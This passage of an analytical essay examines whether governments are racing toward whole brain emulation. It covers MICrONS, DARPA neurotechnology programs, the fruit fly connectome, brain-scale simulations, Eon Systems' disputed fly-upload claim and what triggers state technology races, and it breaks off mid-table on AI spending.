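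In March 2026 Chinese regulators approved an implant, made by the company Neuracle, that helps people with paralysis move their hands. Platt (2026), in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*, calls it the first invasive device of its kind that any country has cleared for routine use, and notes that China's health insurance agency gave it a billing code within 48 hours. The implant sits on the surface of the brain without penetrating it, and it brings China no closer to mapping a person's synapses.

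The American staff paper treats this approval as a warning. It claims that "whoever leads in BCI will have a strategic advantage" in health, the economy and national security. This sounds like the dominance premise applied to implants. According to the paper, interfaces could "enhance American warfighter capabilities", for example by letting soldiers control swarms of drones, and could "train the next-generation of artificial intelligence (AI) models with brain data". The paper calls for the United States to treat brain data as a strategic resource, and criticizes China for having no privacy rules written specifically for these data. It ends with a notice that its content does not necessarily represent the commission's official position.

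The staff don't mention whole brain emulation. The only brain model they propose is a digital model of neural circuits that would predict how brain tissue behaves. Many brain implants fail after about a year, and the model is meant to help engineers choose materials, coatings and batteries that make them last longer.

Private money is also going to brain-computer interfaces. Neuralink raised $600 million in one round in 2025, more than the BRAIN Initiative's budget for 2026. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that the Chinese company BrainCo raised 2 billion yuan (roughly $280 million) in January 2026, and that StairMed has raised more than 1.1 billion yuan within a year. Europe is behind the United States and China. GPPi (2025), a Berlin think tank, finds that Europe is strong in academic research but slow to turn the results into products, and discusses neurotechnology as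 a matter of foreign and security policy. There is therefore an international rivalry over interfaces rather than whole brain emulation.

### A consortium led from Shanghai

China's largest new brain-mapping project is international. On September 20, 2025, scientists met in Shanghai to launch the International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, with Poo as its chair. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) describes a 25-year plan to chart the brains of marmosets, macaques and humans. The members want to identify every type of cell, record which genes each type uses, and trace where each cell's branches lead. The resulting map would be far more detailed than a brain scan, but it would not show every synapse.

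By then, nine institutions had joined from Australia, China, Germany, Hungary, India, South Korea and Spain. More than 100 scientists from 25 countries were taking part as individuals. A central hub in China would image tissue, supply human brains from autopsies, and run a website for sharing data. Shanghai and the central government had promised money but were still negotiating how much.

This counts against the view that China is racing in secret to map the human brain, because scientists from two dozen countries would see the methods and know the people, and would notice if either disappeared. The work also seems too big for one country. Dong Won Kim, a member at Aarhus University in Denmark, told Science that no single institute or nation could map the primate brain at the scale required.

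Cooperation on these terms still gives China some advantages, and the promise to share data is untested. Much of the equipment and human tissue would be in China, and Chinese scientists face fewer barriers to invasive experiments on living monkeys, though Poo promises to meet the ethical standards of every member country. In 2019 he wrote that he hoped for a large international project "led by Chinese scientists" to map neural connections across the whole brain, so national prestige was part of the plan from the start.

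American institutions have stayed out because of tensions with China, although some American scientists joined as individuals. The NIH has also made it harder for the laboratories it funds to work with foreign ones. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science, calls the two countries' efforts "highly complementary", because the BRAIN Initiative has concentrated on the molecules in brain cells and has only begun to map their anatomy. In a race, each side would see that division of labor as a weakness and try to fix it, but so far neither government seems in a hurry to do so.

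### Competitive language and strategic intent

Scientists have good reason to mention rivals when they ask for money. One of the Chinese papers that Hannas and colleagues examined surveyed foreign brain-mapping projects partly to justify China's own, and another alerted readers to such projects while urging more state support. In a 2016 paper, Poo and two co-authors said both that a Chinese pilot project had started before its American, European and Japanese counterparts and that China was well behind advanced countries in technical ability. Both claims may have been true, and both help a request for funding, since an early start reassures officials that the money won't be wasted and a technical lag makes it urgent.

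Some of what sounds like a contest with the United States is probably a contest between Chinese cities for the same national budget. Feng Jianfeng, whose team at Fudan University built the brain-sized model, and his co-authors admitted in a 2019 paper that China had started late, and they proposed a program to make Shanghai predominant in brain-inspired AI. Beijing had its own brain plan and institute.

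American advocates also tailor their arguments to their audience. A coalition concerned with brain diseases led the 150 organizations that wrote to Congress about the BRAIN Initiative, and its chair spoke about future treatments. The commission's staff were writing for people who worry about national security, and they opened with China. They had consulted experts from industry, venture capital, universities and government. Their recommendations include faster clinical trials, clearer rules for approval and Medicare coverage for implants, all of which an implant company would want regardless of competition from China.

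A government's spending is a better guide to its intentions than its scientists' proposals. If scientists talked of a rival mainly to win grants, the money will go to ordinary research with medical or commercial uses, and the results will appear in journals. A state that wanted emulation for power would eventually have to pay for things with little other use, such as imaging one chosen person's entire brain in enough detail to show individual synapses. It would probably also protect that spending when budgets fell. Nothing in the published American or Chinese budgets looks like this. The Chinese case is less clear, because spending is harder to trace and an academy of the Chinese military takes part in the Beijing institute.

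Competitive language can still have unintended consequences, as it may have when Soviet biologists sought military money. A Chinese official reading the American staff paper will find the drone swarms on the second page and the disclaimer only after the recommendations. If Beijing responds, it will probably spend more on implants, since the paper is about them.

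## Defense and intelligence funding of connectomics and neurotechnology

The NIH budget for the BRAIN Initiative does not include American defense and intelligence agencies' own spending on brain research. Most of their disclosed spending has gone to devices that treat people or connect them to machines. The main known exception is MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), an intelligence agency program that paid for a map of the synapses in a cubic millimeter of mouse brain.

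### An intelligence agency's connectome

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, invited proposals for MICrONS in January 2015. IARPA's *MICrONS* gives the purpose as closing "the performance gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition systems". IARPA hoped to do this by working out which algorithms the brain uses and copying them into software. Jacob Vogelstein, who then managed the program, said that an agency may have only one picture of something, or one example of a cyberattack, and must recognize the next case from it. Image-recognition software of the time needed thousands of labeled examples.

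According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016), IARPA divided about $100 million among three teams with different five-year plans. A Harvard team would train rats to recognize objects, record their neurons, and then map the same tissue. A team from Carnegie Mellon and Harvard's Wyss Institute would label each neuron with a DNA barcode and link the barcodes across synapses, which nobody had yet managed. The third team, from Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton, would record and map the brain of a mouse. By 2020, IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* no longer listed the barcoding team among its contractors, and IARPA's later list also omits Harvard.

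*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the cubic millimeter that the third team mapped. Researchers at Baylor showed videos to an awake mouse and recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where technicians worked in shifts around the clock for 12 days to cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 sections. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the sections, producing two petabytes of data. Software at Princeton traced the cells, and the map contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses.

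Most of the map remains uncorrected. By September 2024, people and programs had made more than a million edits, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's signals to other cells. That is less than 2 percent of the 84,000 neurons separated from one another in the larger of the map's two blocks. Bae and colleagues report that an axon needs 100 to 1,000 edits and that a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At that rate, proofreading the axons of all 84,000 neurons would take one person at least 300 years and perhaps more than 3,000.

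The imaging was also slow compared with what an emulation program would need. Five microscopes took half a year to image one cubic millimeter. That is 2.5 microscope-years, about twelve times the imaging time per cubic millimeter in Wellcome's 2023 plan for a mouse brain. At the same pace, a human brain would take three million microscope-years. MICrONS was a large project for neuroscience at $20 million a year, but a crash program might cost $15 billion a year, more than 700 times as much.

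### What happened to the better software

IARPA originally wanted software that could learn from a single example, sort unlabeled data into groups, and pick out the objects in a scene, all with near-human skill. IARPA reports that in mid-2019 the program showed for the first time that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could outperform the best existing one, and that by the end the teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that coped better with noisy images. In its summary, IARPA doesn't give the size of either improvement or claim that the gap with human analysts closed.

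The 2019 result probably owed more to the recordings of neural activity than to the wiring, since the consortium did not release its interactive map until 2021. In 2016 the mathematician David Mumford, who was not part of the program, had praised the plan to collect the data but called its transfer to artificial neural networks "a little more far out".

John Ngai of the NIH is more positive. In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, he says the answer to whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns is now "closer to 'yes'". His agency helped fund the work, though, and the benefits to AI he describes are mostly still to come.

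MICrONS came closest to a working model of its mouse in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). Researchers trained an artificial neural network on the responses of the mouse's neurons to natural videos, then used it to study how each neuron's behavior relates to its structure. The network learned to reproduce the neurons' outputs without copying their wiring, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation. IARPA did not need an emulation, because a useful algorithm would have served its analysts just as well.

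### Why IARPA published the map

IARPA planned from the start to publish the data so that other scientists could contribute ideas. Because the data was open, others also took on some of IARPA's work. According to the Allen Institute, Amazon hosts the data for free and Google contributed storage and computing. Proofreading continues with NIH money through a project that lets outside researchers request corrections to the neurons they want to study. Publishing the data did IARPA very little harm, since a map of mouse cortex reveals nothing about American intelligence work. Any advantage would come from the software, and the agencies could keep secret how they use it.

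IARPA was also open about its role, unlike MKULTRA's managers. In 2017 David Markowitz, who managed MICrONS after Vogelstein, briefed an advisory group of the NIH BRAIN Initiative on IARPA's neuroscience programs.

This openness is good evidence that IARPA did not think a synapse-level map was worth keeping secret. It is weaker evidence about a state that wanted an emulation, since such a state would probably publish its early research too.

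IARPA's other known neuroscience programs also concerned analysts' work. An archived IARPA page lists three besides MICrONS. ICArUS modeled how people make sense of sparse and ambiguous data, KRNS studied how the brain represents concepts, and SHARP looked for ways to improve reasoning without surgery.

### Who would pay for the next step

IARPA has closed its call for proposals, and its page on MICrONS lists no related program. If the agency had expected brain maps to bring dominance, it would presumably have followed the cubic millimeter of brain tissue mapped in MICrONS with something bigger. The civilian NIH has taken over instead, with a program called BRAIN CONNECTS that grew partly out of MICrONS. It aims to map the wiring of a whole mouse brain, and of a human brain at lower resolution.

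Markowitz doubts that any existing funder can sustain this kind of research. In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, he argues that the fruit fly connectome "almost didn't happen". It needed images from the Janelia research campus, IARPA-funded tools, and long-term NIH support for the analysis, and nobody had planned to combine them. He thinks the NIH isn't set up for large, risky projects, and that Janelia and the Allen Institute are too narrow.

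His solution is a private institute with at least $1 billion to start. One of its goals would be "data-constrained emulation of cognitive function at the whole-brain scale". That is closer to whole brain emulation than what managers of intelligence programs usually propose. But he wants general principles for building better AI, and does not propose copying any particular person. He expects the institute to support itself by selling technology, and says 12 companies from MICrONS have raised $170 million.

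Markowitz considers a new government agency but rejects it because of the political difficulties. He also does not appeal to foreign competition, although he had advised Hannas and colleagues on their study of Chinese brain research and would have known how to. He was writing for neuroscientists and promoting an institute, so he had reason to dwell on the faults of existing funders. Still, as a former program manager in American intelligence, he would be unlikely to seek money from philanthropists and technology investors if the intelligence agencies were eager to pay for emulation.

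### DARPA's interfaces and treatments

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, has spent far more on brain research than IARPA is known to have spent. *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a survey in the biology newsletter Codon, counts at least 40 programs in the 24 years to 2023 and more than a billion dollars in grants. The table compares some of the larger or better-documented programs with MICrONS.

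| Program | Began | Known money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAND | About 2004 | At least $150 million | Artificial limbs that amputees control with their brains |
| REMIND | 2009 | About $15 million | An implant that improves memory, tested in rats and primates |
| SUBNETS | 2013 | $70 million over five years | Brain stimulation for depression and post-traumatic stress |
| NESD | Contracts in 2017 | $65 million | A high-capacity implant for hearing, sight and speech |
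| N3 | 2018 | At least $125 million | A wearable interface for healthy service members |
| MICrONS (IARPA) | 2016 | About $100 million | A map of mouse cortex for better software |

The five DARPA programs (HAND, REMIND, N3, SUBNETS and NESD) total at least $425 million, and all of them are for treatment or interfaces. The figures for HAND, REMIND and N3 come from Codon, the SUBNETS budget from Akst, and the NESD figure from Mukherjee (2017), *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Fund Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

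The memory research went furthest toward reading what one person's brain was doing. A second program, RAM, helped researchers test the implant in more than 40 people with epilepsy. The implant recorded patterns of firing in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, then altered them. In one task, patients who received stimulation did 37 percent better at recognizing a picture they had just seen. The method requires a living patient and electrodes in a small part of the brain, so it is far from recovering someone's memories from a scan.

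DARPA's *Neuro-FAST* describes the agency's closest known program to brain mapping and modeling. The program's researchers combined optical tools with mathematical models to see and decode brain activity, partly to understand brain injuries. The Society for Neuroscience lists Neuro-FAST as one of five DARPA programs under the BRAIN Initiative. The other four are mainly for treatment, memory or artificial limbs.

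The military applications now under discussion need a living brain too. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes soldiers who steer drones by thought, scans that detect fatigue, and stimulation that speeds up training. According to the primer, military neurotechnology is still at a very early stage and largely confined to laboratories in a few countries. When DARPA (2019) announced the N3 teams, its program manager imagined service members putting on a headset before a mission and taking it off afterward.

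Outsiders can also easily mistake DARPA's ordinary reticence for a secret program. Underwood (2013) reports in *DARPA Aims to Rebuild Brains* that the agency at first kept its plans for $70 million of BRAIN Initiative money largely to itself, which led to speculation and some outlandish rumors. It then published calls for research on psychiatric treatment and memory loss. The newsletter Codon adds that DARPA rarely updates its project pages and makes the scientists it funds ask permission before they talk to journalists. Agency staff told Codon that past projects weren't classified and that staff were too busy to maintain the website.

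The steady funding also does not seem to be a response to a rival. Eight program managers led most of the programs, and the survey attributes DARPA's interest largely to their enthusiasm and to institutional momentum. None of the programs had yet produced a technology that soldiers or veterans widely used.

### Chinese military research

Less information is public about Chinese military work, and much of it comes from foreign analysts. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that military research institutions in both China and the United States have benefited from their countries' national brain projects. According to the Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon reported in December 2024 that the China Brain Project supports civilian and military applications, including interfaces for controlling machines remotely. The Pentagon has an interest in emphasizing Chinese threats, but both accounts are consistent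 with a military academy's role in the Beijing brain institute.

CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research"* relies on Chinese papers and patents. It rates China's brain-computer interfaces as world-class and finds that researchers and their funders see improving healthy people's mental abilities as a primary goal. Such devices would have obvious military uses, but building them would not require a connectome.

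*Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*, by the China analyst Matthew Brazil, is the most detailed account of a single laboratory. Public websites show that Qiyuan Lab in Beijing employs 1,000-2,000 people under a major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and that since 2023 it has advertised many jobs in brain-computer interfaces, neuroimaging and animal experiments. Brazil also found that hardly any current employees name the laboratory on a professional networking site, and infers that some of their work may be sensitive. That inference is reasonable for a laboratory run by a general, but it does not show that the sensitive work is about brains. The director said in 2024 that the laboratory's main focus was large language models.

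Other claims depend even more on inference. Open Forum's *Mind wars* treats the inclusion of brain-computer interfaces in China's latest five-year plan as a sign that the brain is becoming a domain of strategic competition, though the plan lists them as an industry. T.wai (2026) finds that PLA writers increasingly discuss the brain as something an army could read, enhance or damage, but it also cites a RAND analysis that China's capabilities remain uncertain and may be limited. Military writers often discuss weapons that nobody has built, and reading or damaging an enemy's brain is a different aim from copying one.

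### What classified budgets could hide

Everything known about these programs comes from agencies that chose to disclose them or from traces they left in public. Classified budgets might contain others. A secret repeat of MICrONS would be easy to hide because it would need only five microscopes, a few dozen specialists, and about $20 million a year. The lack of public records is therefore weak evidence that no state has such a program, though any that exists would still be mapping only cubic millimeters of brain tissue.

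Governments may not know much more about one another than the public does. Hannas and colleagues warned in 2020 that the United States had no national organization for monitoring foreign science and technology, and that its fragmentary, uncoordinated efforts gave officials false assurance that it could do this monitoring. An American official who asked whether China had a secret connectome program might have received a confident answer based on very little evidence.

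## Connectome milestones, who reached them and how governments responded

Officials who know little about a rival's secret research can still read its published papers. If visible progress in brain mapping caused states to race, new programs or bigger budgets should have followed the major results since 2024. Four of them are useful tests: a complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, a simulation of a mouse's cortex, a plan to simulate a network as large as the human cortex, and a startup's claim to have uploaded a fly. Governments often take a year or more to change a budget, so it is still early to judge their reaction to the last two.

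### The fruit fly connectome

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used to make it at Janelia, a campus of the private Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected the tracing software's mistakes. American health and intelligence agencies paid for some of the tools and analysis.

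The fly map does not appear to have prompted any government to start a program. The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by a fifth in the American fiscal year that began that October, following a schedule set in 2016, and Congress did not reverse the cut. The brain-mapping consortium that China launched eleven months later invited foreign members and did not aim to map every synapse.

Scientists reacted much faster, because anyone can download the map. By August 2025 one group had run it on an experimental brain-inspired chip (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025). In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the wiring as the layout of an artificial neural network that controls a simulated body. Any state could have had the same data within hours, which may be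 one reason none seems to have feared falling behind.

The American government did fund more of this imaging in September 2026. WAMC's *University of Vermont receives federal grant for advanced brain imaging research* (2026) describes a five-year, $19 million grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to a project that Bock leads. He intends to use the microscopes on lungs, tumors and immune cells as well as brains, and to serve many small projects instead of mapping another giant connectome. A government racing toward whole brain emulation would probably have wanted him to map a larger brain.

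### Brain-sized simulations

In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and four Japanese institutions presented a simulated mouse cortex with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation used more than nine-tenths of Fugaku, a supercomputer that the Japanese research institute RIKEN developed with Fujitsu. The neurons have realistic branches and electrical behavior.

SciTechDaily reports that the biological details came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. Nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex, so the builders estimated which neuron connects to which. Such estimates can need a lot of adjustment. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the electrical activity in an earlier Allen Institute model of a small column of visual cortex did not match recordings from real mice. Researchers improved the model by changing connection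 strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

Markus Diesmann's team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany plans a much larger simulation, at the scale of the human brain, on a supercomputer called JUPITER. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team has shown the machine can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cortex. Diesmann expects large networks to do things that small ones can't. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, objects that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

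European taxpayers fund much of this work. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026), a paper on brain-simulation software, lists the EU's supercomputing partnership, the German research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia as the funders of JEDI, a smaller Jülich machine that gave researchers early access to JUPITER's technology. But governments buy supercomputers for many kinds of research. Fugaku's users also study weather, astronomy and new drugs, so a brain simulation on such a machine is poor evidence that the state wants an emulation.

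A Chinese team has since gone further in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer at a national center in Shenzhen. (This Feng is Guangnan Feng of Sun Yat-sen University, not Jianfeng Feng, whose team built the earlier model at Fudan.) The team divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used one kind of MRI scan to set the number of neurons in each block and another to set the chance that two blocks connect. Each synapse has a randomly drawn strength and delay, which do not change with experience.

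Random wiring also saves memory. When a neuron fires, the program can recreate its connections from a stored random seed instead of looking them up. In a test covering less than 1 percent of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. An emulation could not do this, because no seed would regenerate a particular person's synapses, but it might not need to. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, several times the 1-3 petabytes that Schons thinks a human-scale model of simple neurons would require. At least one state therefore already owns a computer that could hold such a model, though it does not have the brain scan needed to build one.

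These simulations come closest to an international contest, since each team compares its neuron count with those of earlier simulations, and Feng and colleagues claim a new record. But the contest is quite open. Feng's team describes its methods in detail and expects the model to help with epilepsy research and drug testing. The paper's second author earned his master's degree in Tokyo in 2026.

### The claim to have uploaded a fly

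On March 7, 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning its antennae and eating. The next day the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a far more cautious technical account. The table separates what researchers had measured from what they assumed or built.

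| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Measured in one fly (FlyWire) |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Predicted by software from the images |
| Strength of each connection | Assumed from the number of synapses |
| Firing threshold and timing of neurons | Assumed to be the same for every neuron |
| Links from brain to body | Chosen by hand |
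| Leg movements in walking | Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates its taste neurons, and activity spreads through the measured wiring until it reaches a neuron that extends the mouthparts. Two other neurons steer the fly, and another sets its speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon used only a handful. The company also fed in signals from a model of the fly's visual system, but calls them "somewhat 'decorative'" because they barely affected what the fly did.

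Andregg's 91 percent is the score of Philip Shiu's earlier brain model, which had no body, not of the fly in the video. The figure drops to 84 percent without the tests that used light to activate neurons in living flies, according to *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen") in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant. As of mid-October 2026, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the combined system.

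Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered the claim with her own demonstration. Her team connected a model based on the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body, then trained a small network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might also produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

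The objection is convincing for walking, which Eon itself attributes to trained controllers. It is weaker for feeding, because researchers had used the model to predict which neurons would matter and had checked some of those predictions in living flies. The simulated fly is also closer to an emulation than the brain-sized simulations are, because its wiring came from a real animal.

The sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which advocates for emulation. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body's controllers can turn almost any signal into plausible behavior, and that the virtual world may offer only one sensible action at a time. It proposes checking whether the model's internal activity matches a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular, and whether the model has an individual fly's memories. Eon's fly cannot form long-term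 memories, and nobody has shown that it has any from the original fly.

The claim spread widely. *A Fruit Fly's Brain Was Copied Into a Computer. So What?* (2026), a post on a personal website, reports that Chinese internet users presented it as digital immortality. No government is known to have responded.

China's approval of Neuracle's brain implant that same month did cause official concern. In April, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) gathered American experts to discuss brain-computer interfaces, and in September its staff published the paper that treats the approval as a warning. When NSCEB announced the paper, it called China's emerging leadership in the technology "a strategic risk". American officials seem to have worried more about a rival's modest medical device than about an American company's claim to have copied an animal's mind. This is only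 one comparison, and the commission had reasons to study implants before either event.

### Who the leaders are

The leaders in this field are mostly charities and nonprofits, such as Janelia, the Allen Institute, Wellcome and E11 Bio, and companies, such as Google and Eon. Eon wants to emulate a mouse next, but raised only $3.5 million in its first major funding round, which closed in December 2025.

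The donor-funded Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to train an AI model to predict recorded brain activity, but it is not an emulation effort. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental function. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced while scanners record their brains. Researchers hope that combining a scanner precise to the millimeter with one precise to the millisecond will let the model infer finer detail than either can measure. Even if it does, the model will predict how brains respond without copying anyone's synapses. The institute promises to share the data and models.

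Such organizations have little to gain from secrecy. Foundations and nonprofits usually want other scientists to use their results, and a startup needs publicity to attract investors. Andregg did appeal to competition, but he presented emulation as a way for people to keep up with AI and mentioned no rival country.

### How a private leader could draw in a state

Asking for money is the most likely route, and researchers are already doing it. In their 2025 proposal *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask Congress to give the NSF $30 million a year for five years to map the brains of two mice, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. About $50 million would buy equipment and $100 million would cover running costs. They want to compare the circuits that reward social behavior, partly because these might suggest how to train AI systems to be cooperative. They plan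 to have a mouse connectome by the end of the second year, which looks optimistic because a first mouse map alone may cost more than the whole $150 million.

Marblestone and Payne say the project would "lock in US leadership" in several fields, including AI safety, yet they promise to publish every map, so a Chinese laboratory could download the data on the same day as an American one. The United States would still have the microscopes and the people who knew how to use them, which could give it a lead in making the next map. The appeal to leadership is probably also a way to win votes. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded the organization that set it up.

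A program like this could become less open later. The plan ends with a workshop for DARPA, IARPA and other agencies, and its equipment would go to successor projects. A secret successor would start with a working imaging line that Congress had paid for as public science. Nothing in the proposal suggests its authors want this. Another request, the Federation of American Scientists' *Establish a $100M National Lab of Neurotechnology for Brain Moonshots*, bases its case on benefits to health and the economy.

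A military contract could quickly make a small company more secretive. MICrONS cost about $20 million a year, nearly six times what Eon raised in its December round. An agency offering that much could ask for a say in what the company published, and a founder short of money might agree. Outsiders would then see the company's results stop appearing, which is the third sign of a race, even though no rival had done anything. IARPA did not do this with MICrONS, but it had no reason to hide the map it was paying for.

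A government takeover of Eon makes little sense at present. Eon built its fly almost entirely from other people's published work, so the government would get some software and a few engineers, who could resign. It would be far more tempted to seize a firm that had a much faster scanner or the only detailed scan of a human brain. Shulman had this situation in mind when he doubted that a president would leave emulation in private hands.

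Export controls would not suit the present situation any better. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan all make electron microscopes, so several governments would have to agree to restrict sales. Chip restrictions might not stop simulations, since LineShine uses ARM-based processors instead of the graphics chips that American controls mainly target. Nobody can control connectomes that have already been published. A government that announced restrictions would also reveal to rivals that it considered brain mapping strategically important, which could prompt them to start the programs it was trying to prevent.

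### What made Sputnik and AlphaGo triggers

Some public demonstrations have moved governments to act. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year the United States created NASA and the agency now called DARPA, and passed a law to fund science education. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It beat China's Ke Jie in May 2017, and that July China's State Council issued its national AI plan. Work on the plan must have begun before the second match, so the first probably influenced it more. Chinese officials were already interested in AI, and AlphaGo may have sped up a decision they would have made anyway.

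Four features of these events help explain the reaction. Anyone could tell what had happened without trusting a specialist, a foreign rival had done it, it had a clear connection to power, and officials knew roughly what to buy to catch up.

| Event | Easy to judge? | Done by a rival? | Connection to power | Way to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Yes, radios could pick up its signal | Yes, for the US | The rocket was also a nuclear missile | Rockets, engineers, education |
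| AlphaGo | Yes, it won | Yes, for China | Methods useful for many tasks | Chips, data, researchers |
| Fly connectome | No | For China | None obvious | Download it |
| Fugaku and JUPITER | Only their size | Depends on the observer | None obvious | A larger computer |
| Eon's fly | It seemed so, but experts disagreed | For China | None obvious | Most parts are public |
| Neuracle's implant | Yes, regulators approved it | Yes, for the US | Possible military uses | Faster trials, insurance coverage |

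Governments more likely ignored Eon because its simulated fly had no obvious use than because Eon is a startup. AlphaGo also came from a private company, and it set off a state program abroad. A fly that finds virtual banana slices does not threaten anyone, whereas the rocket that launched Sputnik could have carried a warhead to an American city.

These conditions come from two famous cases in which governments reacted, so they do not show how often similar events have no consequences. Neuracle's approval meets most of the conditions but has so far led to a staff paper and no new program. The conditions are therefore more useful for ruling out weak triggers than for predicting a race.

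### Which future milestones would cause alarm

A milestone's warning time is how long a government would have before the first human emulation. The forecasts below are from Schons and the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. Neither gives dates for a primate, so the primate rows are rougher inferences. They assume that a foreign rival reaches the milestone and that independent scientists accept it.

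| Milestone | Warning time | Likely alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome | Nearly two decades at least, perhaps a century | Low |
| Primate connectome | Probably one or more decades | Low to moderate |
| Mouse emulation that passes behavioral tests | 10-20 years (Schons), about 60 (survey medians) | High |
| Primate emulation that passes behavioral tests | Possibly only a few years | Very high |

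A mouse connectome would impress neuroscientists, but officials would probably see a large data file that didn't do anything. The map would also be completed gradually. Under Marblestone and Payne's plan, the first year's data would cover ten cubic millimeters, a fiftieth of the mouse brain. Governments would probably respond with grants, as they have to the fly connectome.

A primate map would be more troubling, because it would show that a scanner could handle a brain closer to a human's. A macaque, a monkey common in laboratories, has about six billion neurons, roughly a fourteenth as many as a person. But emulation would still require a model of how the neurons behave, and officials who asked what the map was for would mostly hear about medicine.

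An emulated mouse could spur governments to act, as Sputnik did, if the test were simple enough. Suppose a laboratory taught a mouse a route through a maze, scanned its brain, and showed that the emulation could follow the same route. A minister could understand that result without technical knowledge. As Brunton's walking fly shows, behavior alone would not prove that the memory came from the scan, because a trained network could learn the maze too. The laboratory would need to test several mice that had learned different routes, let outsiders choose the routes, and stop its engineers from training the emulations on them. If each emulation could follow only its own mouse's route, the memory would almost certainly have come from the scan.

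The result would also meet the other conditions. It would show that a skill can survive copying, as the dominance premise requires, and the next steps would be larger scanners and more computers. A government that believed Schons's dates would have time for a long program. If it believed the survey instead, it could reasonably wait, but it would have to explain its inaction after a rival had copied a mouse that could run mazes. An emulated monkey would alarm states more, but they would probably have reacted to the mouse by then.

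A false claim could cause the same alarm for a while. Brunton's team was able to respond to Eon within about two weeks because it had been working on its own model since December and the main components of Eon's fly were public. If a military laboratory announced that it had emulated a mouse but released only a video, outsiders couldn't check the claim, and a rival government might have to decide what to do before it knew whether the claim was true.

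## Why states race over deep learning instead

No government is known to have responded to Eon's claim that it uploaded a fly, while the American government says openly that it is racing for AI. Advocates of both technologies promise roughly the same thing: software that can replace scarce experts and let its owner pull ahead of everyone else. Since only deep learning has drawn a race, comparing the two helps show what emulation lacks.

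### The money on each side

Four American companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of that pays for things like warehouses, but most of the recent growth is in data centers for AI. The American government's own flagship is the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and applies AI to scientific research. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* gives the commitments to it in the table. The last row is an estimate from the essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*

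| Spending | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four US companies, 2026 | About $725 billion | Private |
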